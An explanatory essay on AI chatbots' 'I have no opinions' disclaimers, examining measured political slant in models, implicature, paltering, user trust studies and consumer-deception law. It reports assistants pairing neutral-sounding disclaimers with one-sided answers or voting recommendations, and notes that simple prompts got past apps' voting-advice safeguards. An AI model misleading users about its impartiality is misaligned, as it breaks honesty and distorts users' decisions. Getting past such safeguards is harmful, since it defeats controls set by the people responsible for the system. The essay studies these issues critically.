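# When AI assistants say they have no opinions: implied neutrality and user trust

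## What is an assistant claiming when it says it has no opinions?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok are chatbots built on large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text to generate replies to users. About half of US adults now use such chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the pollster asks.

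Assistants often begin answers to contested questions with a no-opinion claim, a statement that they have no personal views, opinions or political positions. A typical example is "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions or political beliefs." A user may infer from this that the answer will favour no side, though the assistant hasn't said so. This unstated message is implied neutrality. If the answer does favour a side, the user has been falsely reassured and may read it less carefully as a result.

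The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. The article raises the concern that the government would then decide what counts as ideological.

### Three statements that sound alike

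"I have no opinions" describes the assistant, "I will not share an opinion" describes what it will do in this conversation, and "My answers favour no side" describes the text the user is about to read. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

Assistants often decline to advise voters. In replies to midterm questions collected by the marketing-analytics company Evertune, ChatGPT answered "I can't tell you who you should vote for", and Gemini called the decision "a personal choice". Neither reply makes clear whether the assistant has views. ChatGPT also offered "a neutral comparison", which promises that the answer itself will be neutral. Companies make that promise too. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who said that Gemini gives "balanced responses that don't favor any political ideology", and an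 OpenAI spokesperson who described ChatGPT as built "to be objective by default".

Someone can decline to share an opinion and still have one, as judges and civil servants often do. Refusals can also be uneven. In spring 2023, researchers at the think tank Brookings confirmed a claim circulating on Twitter that ChatGPT would decline to write a poem about Donald Trump but would write one about Joe Biden. A few weeks later it would write both. A reply can also open with a refusal and go on to make a recommendation. *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025), published by the conservative site PJ Media, describes how its writer asked Grok on election day in November 2025 how to fill in a California ballot measure on congressional districts. Grok replied "I can't vote for you", then advised marking yes and supplied a mock ballot showing where. This is a single exchange,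 which a hostile writer chose to publish.

Whether "I have no opinions" is true depends on what an opinion is. If an opinion requires conscious conviction, the claim may well be correct. If it requires only a stable disposition to prefer one option, the claim looks doubtful, since models do express preferences when a prompt demands them. In the *AI Roundtable Poll*, a forced-choice poll by the software company Opper, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the Democratic Party and explained that it prioritised positions associated with that party on healthcare, labour and climate. The model may only have been completing the task it was set, however, and one poll cannot decide between these readings. Either way, an assistant can give unbalanced answers without having opinions.

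### How a disclaimer and a slanted answer fit together

In an invented example, a user asks whether her city should adopt rent control. The assistant replies that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions on housing policy. It explains that rent control protects families from sudden increases, that tenants' groups and several housing researchers support it, and that it has helped long-standing residents stay in their neighbourhoods. It ends by noting that landlords oppose such laws because of the effect on their income.

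Every sentence of that answer could be true, but the assistant has left out economists' usual objection that owners respond by letting fewer flats, which hurts people still looking for one. It has also framed the dispute as family security against landlord income and cited researchers on only one side. A different answer could start with the same disclaimer, focus on shrinking supply and neglected buildings, and mention at the end that tenant activists disagree. Because the disclaimer fits both answers, it doesn't help the user tell which one she is reading.

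Slant is the tilt of a single answer towards one side, through selection, framing, emphasis or sourcing. Lean is a model's tendency to slant the same way over many answers. A model that slants left on housing and right on policing may show almost no lean on average, but a user who asks only about housing will still tend to get an answer that slants left. Aldahoul, Ibrahim, Varvello and colleagues (2025) compared 31 language models with legislators, judges and a representative sample of US voters, and argue that the models' small overall partisan preference was the net result of offsetting extreme views on particular topics.

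### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 The Washington Post published a test of how current models answer political questions. The reporter, Kevin Schaul, took more than two dozen questions from earlier research at Dartmouth and Stanford, on topics such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and the electoral college. He sent them to each model through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect a model to their own software, and asked for answers of at most 30 words. A reporter read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

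Business Today reports the full breakdown for four developers, and The Decoder identifies the model versions.

| Model | Left-leaning only | Both sides | Right-leaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave left-only answers 70% of the time. Arya gave them half the time, although the right-wing social network Gab markets it as built on conservative principles.

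The samples are small. GPT-5.5's 3% comes from one right-only answer, which implies about thirty questions. The gap between Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% would then be a single answer. The wide gaps are more reliable. Schaul also asked every model each question five times and used an OpenAI model to classify the repeated answers. Its classifications matched the reporter's scoring in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed roughly stable.

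The companies objected. OpenAI could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the one-sided Gemini answers. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the test does not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude generally has more room for context. The thirty-word limit may explain part of the result, since a model may drop a weaker or less familiar argument that it would include in a longer answer. But the limit can't explain all of it, because Gemini fitted both sides into 93% of its answers under the same limit.

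More importantly for no-opinion claims, the instructions also told the models not to write in the first person, which ruled out the sentence "I have no opinions." The test therefore measured slant in answers without that disclaimer. It shows that these models can produce one-sided political text on ordinary questions, but it cannot show how often such text follows a no-opinion claim.

The scoring also treats an answer as balanced when it presents two sides, which is debatable. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, and few people would fault the other models for giving a one-sided answer.

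A different test of the same four models as in the table reverses the ranking. The AI-evaluation company Vetto had a simulated user hold conversations of 26 to 30 messages with each model across 54 scenarios, and a panel of four models judged whether the assistant had stayed neutral. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Vetto's test measures whether a model stays neutral under pressure from a user, whereas the Post's looks at the first thing a model produces, so anyone who calls one of these assistants neutral has to specify which kind of neutrality they mean. Vetto also concedes that its judges may carry political biases.

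### The Convovo study

Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor in the 2026 midterm elections. ChatGPT and Grok both declined to recommend anyone in their consumer apps. But through the API, Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two models agreed on a candidate in fewer than a tenth of the races.

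This result depends heavily on the prompt, which told the model, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." A forced choice like this shows the direction of a preference but not its size. If a model slightly favors the Democrat in every race and always names the candidate it favors, it will name the Democrat every time, just as a fervent partisan would. So 97% is evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol leans the same way very consistently, but it doesn't show how far the model leans or whether a reader would notice the lean in an ordinary answer.

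A follow-up on 30 races suggests that the two models reached their choices in different ways. With web search switched off, ChatGPT's model still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok refused in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", meaning the numerical parameters fixed by training, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. In its original answers, Grok had cited a Christian conservative voter guide 39% of the time and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, 23% of the time. Thirty races is a small sample, and the French technology site Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that some of the Grok requests carried extra instructions that the researchers could not see. Those instructions may have shaped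 the searches.

During Japan's Lower House election of February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI a large set of invented voter profiles and asked which party each voter should choose. All five recommended the Japanese Communist Party for profiles with left-leaning policy stances. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes this result to which sources the models could access. Such a model could truthfully say it has no opinion about Japanese politics and still direct its users to one party.

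### Does the gap appear in the apps people use?

OpenAI replied to the Convovo study that using a developer API with a prompt demanding a recommendation "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. The company has a point about outright recommendations. The Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the election, they sent questions through the users' own accounts. Two AI judges found an explicit recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The partisan differences that did appear seemed to come from emphasis, and partly tracked the user's own politics.

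The refusals were less consistent than that figure suggests. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) repeated the exercise about a week after the election, asking whom the user should have voted for given a priority such as childcare costs. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. The share of such answers citing Democracy Works, OpenAI's official source of voting information, had fallen from 78% to zero. These preliminary analyses suggest that a refusal to advise reflects how the product is configured in a given week. Parikh said that simple prompts got past the apps' safeguards and produced much the same recommendations as the API had. An earlier Brookings test of seven chatbots also found most political guardrails easy to circumvent, except those of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

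An app and its API may differ in more than their refusals. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good compared Claude's election answers through both channels and found them comparable, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), but its study looked at factual errors, and equally accurate answers can still differ in slant. The Princeton figures compare answers with and without the user's stored history, so they don't measure ChatGPT's overall lean. For now, the gap between neutral-sounding disclaimers and one-sided output is well documented in models under terse or forced instructions, but there is less evidence from the apps, where most users see the disclaimers.

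### From the claim to the user's decision

None of these tests measured how users responded to a no-opinion claim. A slanted answer alone doesn't show that a user was misled.

Perceived neutrality is how impartial a user believes an assistant or an answer to be, regardless of its measured slant. Trust is the user's belief that the assistant is competent and fair, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Reliance is changing a view, a choice or an allocation of money because of the answer. Trust is undue when it exceeds what the answer's accuracy and balance warrant.

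People can rely on AI more or less than their trust ratings suggest. Sean Westwood, a Dartmouth political scientist, told The Washington Post that Democrats and Republicans alike do not trust AI to be neutral and keep it "at arm's length from their votes". Yet someone who doubts chatbots may still rely heavily on a particular answer when checking it would take all evening. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat faced with 61 candidates for governor, who uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates matched his values. According to The New Republic, he narrowed the field to two and finished the whole ballot in half an hour. He relied on Claude, however he might have rated his trust in it. Conversely, a committed partisan may rate an answer as perfectly fair and still vote as she always meant to.

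A good study measures both users' trust in an assistant and its effect on their choices. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, some of whom used an AI voter guide built on nonpartisan data. Those who used the guide rated it as trustworthy and unbiased. They also chose candidates who fitted their policy preferences better than those chosen by voters who used their own preferred sources. The ratings alone would not have shown whether the guide affected voters' choices.

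The suspicion about no-opinion claims is that they suggest to the user that the answers are impartial, that this suggestion raises her trust, and that the added trust leads her to rely on a slanted answer more than she otherwise would. The Post and Convovo tests bear on whether the answers are slanted, which this suspicion assumes, but they don't test any of its three steps.

Any one of these links can fail on its own. Users may dismiss "I have no opinions" as boilerplate, take it as a promise of impartiality but not believe it, or believe it and still notice the missing argument. If the disclaimer barely changes how neutral the assistant seems, it will have little influence on persuasion, even if perceived neutrality has a strong effect. Slanted text may also persuade people without a disclaimer because it contains good arguments for one side, so an experiment in which a slanted answer changes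 minds is not by itself evidence against the no-opinion claim.

Researchers could easily test this directly by giving two groups the same slanted answer, with the no-opinion sentence at the top for only one group, and comparing both their ratings and their choices. No published experiment appears to have done this.

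## Does "I have no opinions" imply "my answers are impartial"?

An assistant that says it has no opinions is describing itself. The claim can mislead a user about slant only if she also infers that the assistant's answer is impartial. The argument starts with this inference, and most of the evidence on it comes from research on people talking to other people.

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how listeners get more from a remark than its literal meaning. He called the extra message a conversational implicature. One of his examples is a teacher's reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The letter contains no criticism, but a reader will conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, because the teacher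 would have mentioned any talent for it.

In Grice's account, listeners assume speakers are cooperating with them. Cooperative speakers give enough information, try to tell the truth, keep to the point and speak clearly. When a remark seems to fall short of these standards, the listener looks for an unstated meaning that would make sense of it.

### How the user gets there

Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise taxes on the wealthy. The assistant begins "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" and then writes four paragraphs about taxes. On Grice's account, she could reason as follows:

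1. I asked about taxes, and the assistant has told me something about itself.
2. A cooperative speaker wouldn't open with an irrelevant remark, so this one probably bears on my question.
3. It would do so if it helped me to read the four paragraphs that follow.
4. A speaker's opinions usually matter to an answer because they colour it. A committed opponent of the tax would pick different facts from a committed supporter.
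5. So the remark is useful to me if it means that nothing has coloured this answer.
6. The assistant has added nothing to block that conclusion, so I can accept it.

Few users would spell out the inference from "I have no opinions" to "my answers are impartial," but Grice required only that a listener be able to. The inference makes sense for abortion and taxes because people expect answers on those subjects to follow the speaker's politics. They don't expect that of a lentil soup recipe, so the same sentence would be odd there.

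Grice's account also predicts that "I have no opinions" will imply neutrality more strongly when users ask about the issue than when they ask for the assistant's view. If a user asks "What do you think about abortion?", "I have no opinions" answers her question directly, so she doesn't need to look for a further message to make the reply relevant.

Grice tied implicature to what the speaker intends, and an assistant may not intend anything. A user who reads "I have no opinions" can still conclude that the answers are impartial. She may also think of the company as the speaker, since it trained the assistant to talk this way. Whether she trusts the answers too much depends on what she believes, regardless of whether anyone intended her to believe it.

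Grice also distinguished implicature from literal meaning by whether the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. An assistant can coherently say "I have no personal opinions, but my answers may still lean to one side", so a no-opinion claim is not, strictly speaking, a claim that its answers are balanced. It would contradict itself if it said "This answer favours no side, but it may lean to one side". Context can also cancel the implication. A user who asks for the strongest case for a wealth tax won't expect balance, even if the assistant first says it has no opinions.

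### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

The reasoning above relies on an unstated and false premise, that only opinions can slant an answer. A bathroom scale can read two kilos too heavy without having an opinion about anyone's weight. A language model can slant an answer because its training text contained more of one side's arguments, because the people who rated its drafts preferred certain phrasings, or because a web search returned partisan pages. In the Convovo follow-up, Grok stopped naming Republicans once the researchers switched off its web search, so its earlier choices don't seem to have come from a settled conviction.

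The reverse inference fails as well. A debate coach with fierce views on abortion can write a scrupulously fair briefing on it.

Inferring impartiality from a lack of opinions is a decent rule of thumb with people, because human slant often comes from conviction or self-interest. Someone with no stake in a planning dispute, for example, is a good person to ask about it. The user's mistake is applying the rule to an AI assistant, whose slant has other sources.

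### Misleading someone with a true sentence

An assistant's claim to have no opinions can leave the user with a false belief even if the claim is true. People mislead each other this way deliberately. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression. It differs from an ordinary lie because the statement is true, and from a lie of omission because the speaker does more than withhold information. The paper opens with Bill Clinton's statement in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The statement was accurate because it was in the present tense and the relationship had ended months earlier.

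In their face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated its sale. The land was worth far more to a commercial developer than to a residential one. Each student asked the buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, whether he planned to develop it commercially. Every buyer did, but only some admitted it. Others lied and said the plan was residential, and others paltered with lines such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

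Afterwards, 92% of sellers who heard the truth believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The difference between the palter and the lie was not statistically significant. The false belief lowered the price sellers would accept, from an average of $53.6 million after the truth to $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie.

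Before the sellers learned the truth, their trust in the buyer averaged 5.05 out of 7 after a palter and 4.67 after an honest answer, which is not a significant difference. So a true but misleading sentence can affect what people do without changing their trust ratings. Once the researchers revealed the buyer's plans, trust fell by 1.85 points among sellers who had heard the palter and by 2.24 among those who had heard the lie.

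Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, has since faced accusations of data fraud in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators recorded who gathered the data, three of the other four authors said she helped collect data for only one study in this paper, the pilot survey in which 52% of 184 executives admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations. The fourth did not know. If the three are right, the land experiment does not depend on data she collected.

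Like the buyer's line about residential property, a no-opinion claim is a true statement about one thing that leads the listener to a false belief about something closely related. But the situations differ in important ways. The buyers had coaching in how to mislead, and the sellers already knew that the buyer ran a residential development firm, which made the false conclusion easier to draw. A user can see the whole answer and may notice that an argument is missing. The experiment shows that a true statement can mislead people about as well as a lie, but it doesn't show that a no-opinion claim does so.

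Whether a no-opinion claim counts as paltering also depends on intent, because people palter knowingly. The label fits badly if the company doesn't know that its model leans, but better if it has measured a lean and still trains the assistant to open with the disclaimer. The user's question may also matter, since Rogers and colleagues found that people judge a palter more harshly when it answers a direct question. "I'm an AI, so I have no political opinions" is most misleading as a reply to "Are you politically biased?"

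### Perhaps users just skip it

A user who has seen the same sentence above fifty answers has good reason to stop reading it. If the assistant opens every political answer this way, she learns nothing from the sentence about the answer on her screen. Her reasoning stops at the second step. She already has an explanation for the sentence, that the company puts it everywhere, so she doesn't look for a relevant message.

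If most users read the no-opinion claim as boilerplate, it does little harm of its own, but it doesn't protect anyone either. Users fall back on what they already expected, and someone who thinks machines are naturally more objective than people may trust a slanted answer just as much without the claim. If this reading is right, newcomers should respond to the claim more than regular users do, which would be easy to check.

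### Perhaps they hear an evasion

A more suspicious user might conclude that someone is hiding a view. In eleven experiments with a total of 4,383 participants, Silver and Shaw (2022, *When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires*) found that people often react this way when another person declines to take sides.

The first tested what observers think such a person really believes. Participants read about a public figure, such as a judge asked about abortion, who replied that the issue was complex and that he couldn't take a side. The researchers varied only the politics of his audience. On a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative), participants placed him at +1.11 when he addressed liberals and −0.89 when he addressed conservatives. They assumed he disagreed with his audience, presumably because he would otherwise have had no reason to keep quiet.

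This suspicion reduced trust, often by more than open disagreement did. In one experiment, a businessman considering a run for office either declined to take a side on whether American football players should be allowed to kneel during the national anthem or openly disagreed with his audience. Participants rated their trust in him at 3.48 out of 7 when he declined and 5.39 when he disagreed. Even participants who shared the audience's view trusted him more when he disagreed with it than when he declined to take a side.

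Silver and Shaw also put money at stake. Participants stated their view on gun ownership, learned how a partner had responded, and then played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. They cooperated with 90% of partners who agreed with them, 73% of those who disagreed and 71% of those who had declined to take a side. The last two figures are statistically indistinguishable, so the distrust seen in the ratings did not reduce cooperation more than disagreement did. It did affect whom people chose to play with. In another group, 61% chose a partner who disagreed with them over one who had declined to take a side.

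Newer research has found something similar. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) describes eleven studies, co-led by Gabrielle Adams of the University of Virginia, in which people were sceptical of those who claimed to be neutral on controversial issues. Adams said participants judged them "basically as immoral as someone who holds an opposing viewpoint."

Most of Silver and Shaw's speakers, however, refused to share a view, which is closer to "I will not share an opinion" than to "I have no opinions". One experiment compared several reasons for staying out of a dispute, some of which resemble things assistants say. Participants imagined that their friends had asked a new acquaintance about gun control. Higher figures in the middle column mean that participants suspected the acquaintance of disagreeing with them more strongly.

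| How the acquaintance responds | Suspected disagreement (−3 to +3) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Openly disagrees | 1.52 | 5.29 |
| Would rather not take sides, no reason given | 0.81 | 4.46 |
| Tries not to discuss politics with friends | 0.78 | 4.80 |
| Thinks both sides have good arguments | 0.27 | 4.97 |
| Doesn't know enough to have an opinion | 0.23 | 5.04 |

The acquaintance in the bottom row, who claims to have no opinion, is the closest human equivalent to an assistant that says the same. Participants were least suspicious of this acquaintance and did not trust them significantly less than the one who openly disagreed. However, they rated this acquaintance's knowledge of the subject at 2.79 out of 7, against 4.19 for the one who disagreed. An assistant would probably avoid seeming less knowledgeable, because it follows the disclaimer with several fluent paragraphs on the topic.

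### When the distrust disappears

Silver and Shaw argue that people object to strategic concealment rather than to neutrality itself. In one of their two tests, a county judge told an interviewer, "I'm not sure what I think. Consider me neutral." Trust in him was 3.19 if he was seeking re-election and 3.86 if he was about to retire. He seemed more honest when he had less to gain from hiding his views, although 3.86 is still slightly below the middle of the scale.

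In the other experiment, the distrust almost disappeared when people believed that the speaker had no hidden view. A businesswoman running for office told voters that she couldn't take a side on border security. Some participants also read a private conversation in which she reminded her husband that she had always been neutral on the subject. Trust in her averaged 3.04 without that conversation and 5.02 with it, about the same as the 5.21 she received for openly opposing her audience.

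A user who thinks that a chatbot is software with no convictions and no career may assume that it meets this condition, since it would have no view to hide and no motive for hiding one. But that belief has to come from somewhere other than the chatbot's claim to have no opinions. The businesswoman's remark to her husband was convincing because she had no audience to impress. An assistant's disclaimer is public and suits the company that trained it, so a doubtful user has little reason to take it as proof.

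Another user may consider the company behind the software. OpenAI and Google sell to customers on both sides of politics and have regulators to placate. If she thinks their staff are mostly liberal, "I have no opinions" could look to her much like the judge's answer two weeks before an election. The condition then fails, and the disclaimer may make her more wary of the answer.

The sentence "I have no opinions" may reassure some users and make others wary. If an experiment adds it to half its answers and compares average ratings, the two reactions could cancel out, and the result would look as though everyone had ignored the sentence. Researchers would therefore also have to ask participants whether they think the assistant, or the company behind it, has views to hide.

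Believing that an assistant has no opinions removes users' suspicion, but it also supports the inference that its answers are impartial, which could mislead them. The border-security experiment gives a hint of how an assistant might benefit from being believed. Participants trusted the sincerely neutral businesswoman no more than they trusted the open opponent, but they were more willing to vote for her (3.97 out of 7, against 3.07). If assistants benefit in the same way, the effect might appear in what users do with an answer before it appears in their trust ratings.

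Users might also excuse an assistant because neutrality seems to be part of its job. Silver and Shaw suspect that judges, senior civil servants and journalists escape some of the distrust for this reason, but they didn't test the idea, and the judges in their scenarios still drew suspicion.

The closest experiment with chatbots suggests that people are less suspicious of machines than of other people. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), roughly 80 participants talked with a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or took a balanced position. Average trust scores were 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. This reverses Silver and Shaw's ranking, in which people trusted an open opponent more than someone who stayed out of the issue. But the comparison is loose, because a chatbot that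 discusses both sides is not staying out of the issue. Two participants also complained that the opposing chatbot kept changing its mind, which would hurt trust whatever its stance. The researchers varied the chatbot's position but did not test the statement "I have no opinions", so the study can't show which of the three readings users adopt.

### When would it count as a promise?

"I have no opinions" is a description, whereas a promise commits someone to future conduct. An assistant could hardly keep or break a promise in its own right, but the company behind it could. A company that describes its chatbot's answers as balanced, as Google does, has some power to make that true.

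In conversation, an assistant's claim to have no opinions can become the basis for an assurance of fairness. If a user asks "Can I count on you for a fair summary?" and the assistant replies "Yes, I have no political opinions," it has assured her that the summary will be fair and given its lack of opinions as the reason. She is entitled to hold someone to that assurance. If the assistant opens an answer with "I have no political opinions" without being asked, it is only describing itself, though she may infer an assurance from the description.

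Consumer law in the United States doesn't depend on this distinction. Under the Federal Trade Commission's Policy Statement on Deception (1983), a company deceives consumers if three conditions hold:

- It makes a representation, omits something or follows a practice that is likely to mislead.
- The consumer it is likely to mislead is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about the product.

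The Commission looks at the overall impression, so a company can deceive people with a literally true sentence, even without intending to. If reasonable consumers could take two meanings from a claim and one of them is false, the policy holds the company responsible for the false one. A company therefore couldn't defend a no-opinion claim simply by showing that most users don't take the false meaning from it.

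A regulator would still have a lot to prove. When a claim is only implied, the Commission often needs evidence of how consumers understand it, such as a survey showing that a meaningful share of users infer impartiality. It would also have to show that the implied claim is false. That requires an agreed measure of slant, but two of the tests in the previous section ranked the same four models in nearly opposite orders. Companies could also argue that a phrase such as "objective by default" is puffery, a boast so vague that the law expects consumers to discount it.

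### The Missouri letters

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, tried to apply a state consumer law to chatbots. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative group asked six chatbots to "rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism", and several put Donald Trump last. In his announcement, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, he asked whether the companies had trained chatbots to give biased results "while advertising themselves to be neutral". His question comes close to treating neutrality as a claim that companies make to consumers.

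The letters are weaker than the announcement. Writing to Microsoft's chief executive, the Missouri Attorney General (2025) expressed concern that the company's representations to Missouri consumers were "factually inaccurate" and cited the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which covers false advertising and deception. But the letter doesn't quote Microsoft claiming to be neutral or mention a no-opinion claim. It contains only a paraphrase, "We're supposed to believe that your chatbots simply ferret out facts". The Attorney General asked for Microsoft's "voluntary compliance" in answering questions and handing over documents.

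The two documents also differ on which chatbots ranked Trump last. The announcement names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini, while the letter to Microsoft includes Copilot among the three. Either way, the ranking is a poor test of slant, because people will dispute any answer a chatbot gives and any complete ranking has to put somebody last.

Lawyers and commentators read the episode differently. *State AGs and Mark Twain Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* (2025), a law firm's commentary, treats the letters as raising an ordinary misrepresentation concern under the state's consumer-protection statute. Kazaryan and Haek, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, see "jawboning", or informal government pressure on speech, and note that Bailey had sued the Biden administration over the same practice. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* says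 Bailey's complaint amounted to the companies not censoring their models enough.

The free-speech objection is strongest when an official complains about what a chatbot concluded, as Bailey did. It would be weaker against a case built on a specific advertisement that promised balance, with evidence that consumers relied on that promise and that the answers were measurably one-sided. No court is known to have decided such a case or ruled on whether an assistant's "I have no opinions" is a claim of neutrality that its maker can be held to.

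## Do people expect a chatbot to be impartial before it says anything?

How much a no-opinion claim can raise a user's trust depends on what she believed before she read it. In an invented example, a user thinks a fair assistant would open with "I have no opinions" nine times out of ten, and a slanted one would do so six times out of ten. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of fairness. If she was 50% confident that the assistant was fair, she should now be 60% confident. If she started at 90%, she should rise only to 93%, and if she started at 10%, to 14%. If she thinks slanted assistants use the sentence just as often as fair ones, it shouldn't change her confidence.

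An AI assistant's claim to have no opinions can have the most effect on people who haven't decided whether it is impartial. But one well-known theory in media psychology suggests that many people already assume machines are impartial.

### The machine heuristic

In 2008 S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Pennsylvania State University, described the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that treats machines as more objective than people because they lack human motives. For example, a reader who learns that software picked the day's top stories may assume that the selection is free of ideology because no editor made it, even if she doesn't know how the software works.

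The best-known test of the idea, Sundar and Jinyoung Kim's *Machine Heuristic* (2019), concerned credit cards rather than politics. It had 160 people make an airline reservation through an online agent that was either a human or a machine. Participants were more willing to give their card details to the machine. Strong believers in the rule of thumb disclosed more to the machine than weak believers did, while the two groups treated the human agent alike, as one would expect if the belief itself made the difference.

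But trusting a machine with a card number is different from trusting it to describe the abortion debate fairly. Someone can be sure that a cash machine won't steal her money and still not know whether a chatbot leans left.

Researchers measure the heuristic in two main ways. Some ask people how much they agree with general statements about machines, which measures the strength of the belief before they encounter a chatbot. Others show everyone the same text, tell half of them that a machine wrote it and the other half that a person did, and compare how the groups rate the source on pairs of words such as "objective" and "subjective". These label experiments are closer to the experience of using a chatbot, but they are harder to interpret because people may rate a machine lower if they think it is incompetent, even if they also think it is impartial.

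It is also unclear whether the heuristic is a standing belief that only some people hold or a judgement that a machine label triggers in nearly everyone. If it is a standing belief, only the people who hold it will respond to the label. The credit-card result fits a standing belief.

On average, readers in the label experiments don't find a text more credible when it is attributed to a machine. Graefe and Bohlken's meta-analysis (2020) of twelve studies of automated news found no overall difference in credibility between articles by software and articles by journalists. When experimenters varied the label, readers gave higher ratings to articles they believed a person had written. Wang and Huang's meta-analysis (2024) found that attributing a text to AI slightly lowers its credibility. Sundar and Maria Molina have also written about a "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines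 lack people's flexibility in interpretation and judgement. The same person can hold both beliefs, trusting software to add up figures without favouritism but not to weigh two moral arguments.

Credibility includes accuracy as well as fairness, so these averages don't show that people think machines are partisan. A proper test of the heuristic would need to measure objectivity separately.

### When the alternative is a scientist

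Researchers in Germany measured this in an experiment in February 2024. They asked 1,059 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Participants then read the same information from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a human scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". The researchers predicted that the chatbot would score higher, because people might suspect a scientist of personal bias.

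Participants rated the chatbot lower than the scientist on seven-point scales of trustworthiness (5.11 versus 5.64) and credibility of the information (4.96 versus 5.38). They also thought the scientist was more objective, which is the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts.

Perceived objectivity did seem to matter, however. Once the researchers controlled for how objective each source appeared, the gap in credibility almost disappeared and the gap in trustworthiness shrank by more than half. So people may well trust sources they see as objective, as the theory holds, without seeing a chatbot as more objective than a professor. This part of the analysis is weaker than the main comparison because participants rated objectivity and trust in the same sitting, and the ratings were so closely correlated that a general good impression could have produced both.

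The way the text appeared affected perceived objectivity about as much as its source did. Half the participants watched it appear gradually with typing indicators, as in a live chat, and the other half saw it all at once. Participants rated the live version as more objective, whether it came from ChatAI or the professor. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought the live version would feel more human. A chat window may therefore make an answer seem somewhat more impartial, even without a disclaimer.

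Sunscreen is not a political topic, and participants didn't consider it very important. The text also ended by recommending the product, a judgement people may prefer to leave to an expert. Beckmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference on vaccination, which is more contentious. People rated arguments lower when a label attributed them to AI than when it attributed them to medical experts or when there was no label.

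Still, a professor is a high standard for comparison. The chatbot's 5.11 is well above the middle of the scale, and a politician or a television pundit might have scored lower.

### When the alternative is the news

Regular chatbot users often compare chatbots with a source they dislike. Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Action, Ease & Personalization*, report on interviews that the Center for News, Technology & Innovation held in October 2025 with 53 people, 26 in India and 27 in the United States. All used a chatbot at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. They shared their screens and described what they were doing, so the interviewers could observe their habits as well as hear their opinions.

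Some interviewees worried about bias in chatbots, while others thought chatbots were less biased than their other sources. The researchers don't report how many held each view, because interviews of this kind can't show how common a view is.

One American user said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so cannot provide biased information. This user wrongly inferred impartiality from a lack of opinions, the same mistake a chatbot invites when it says it has no opinions.

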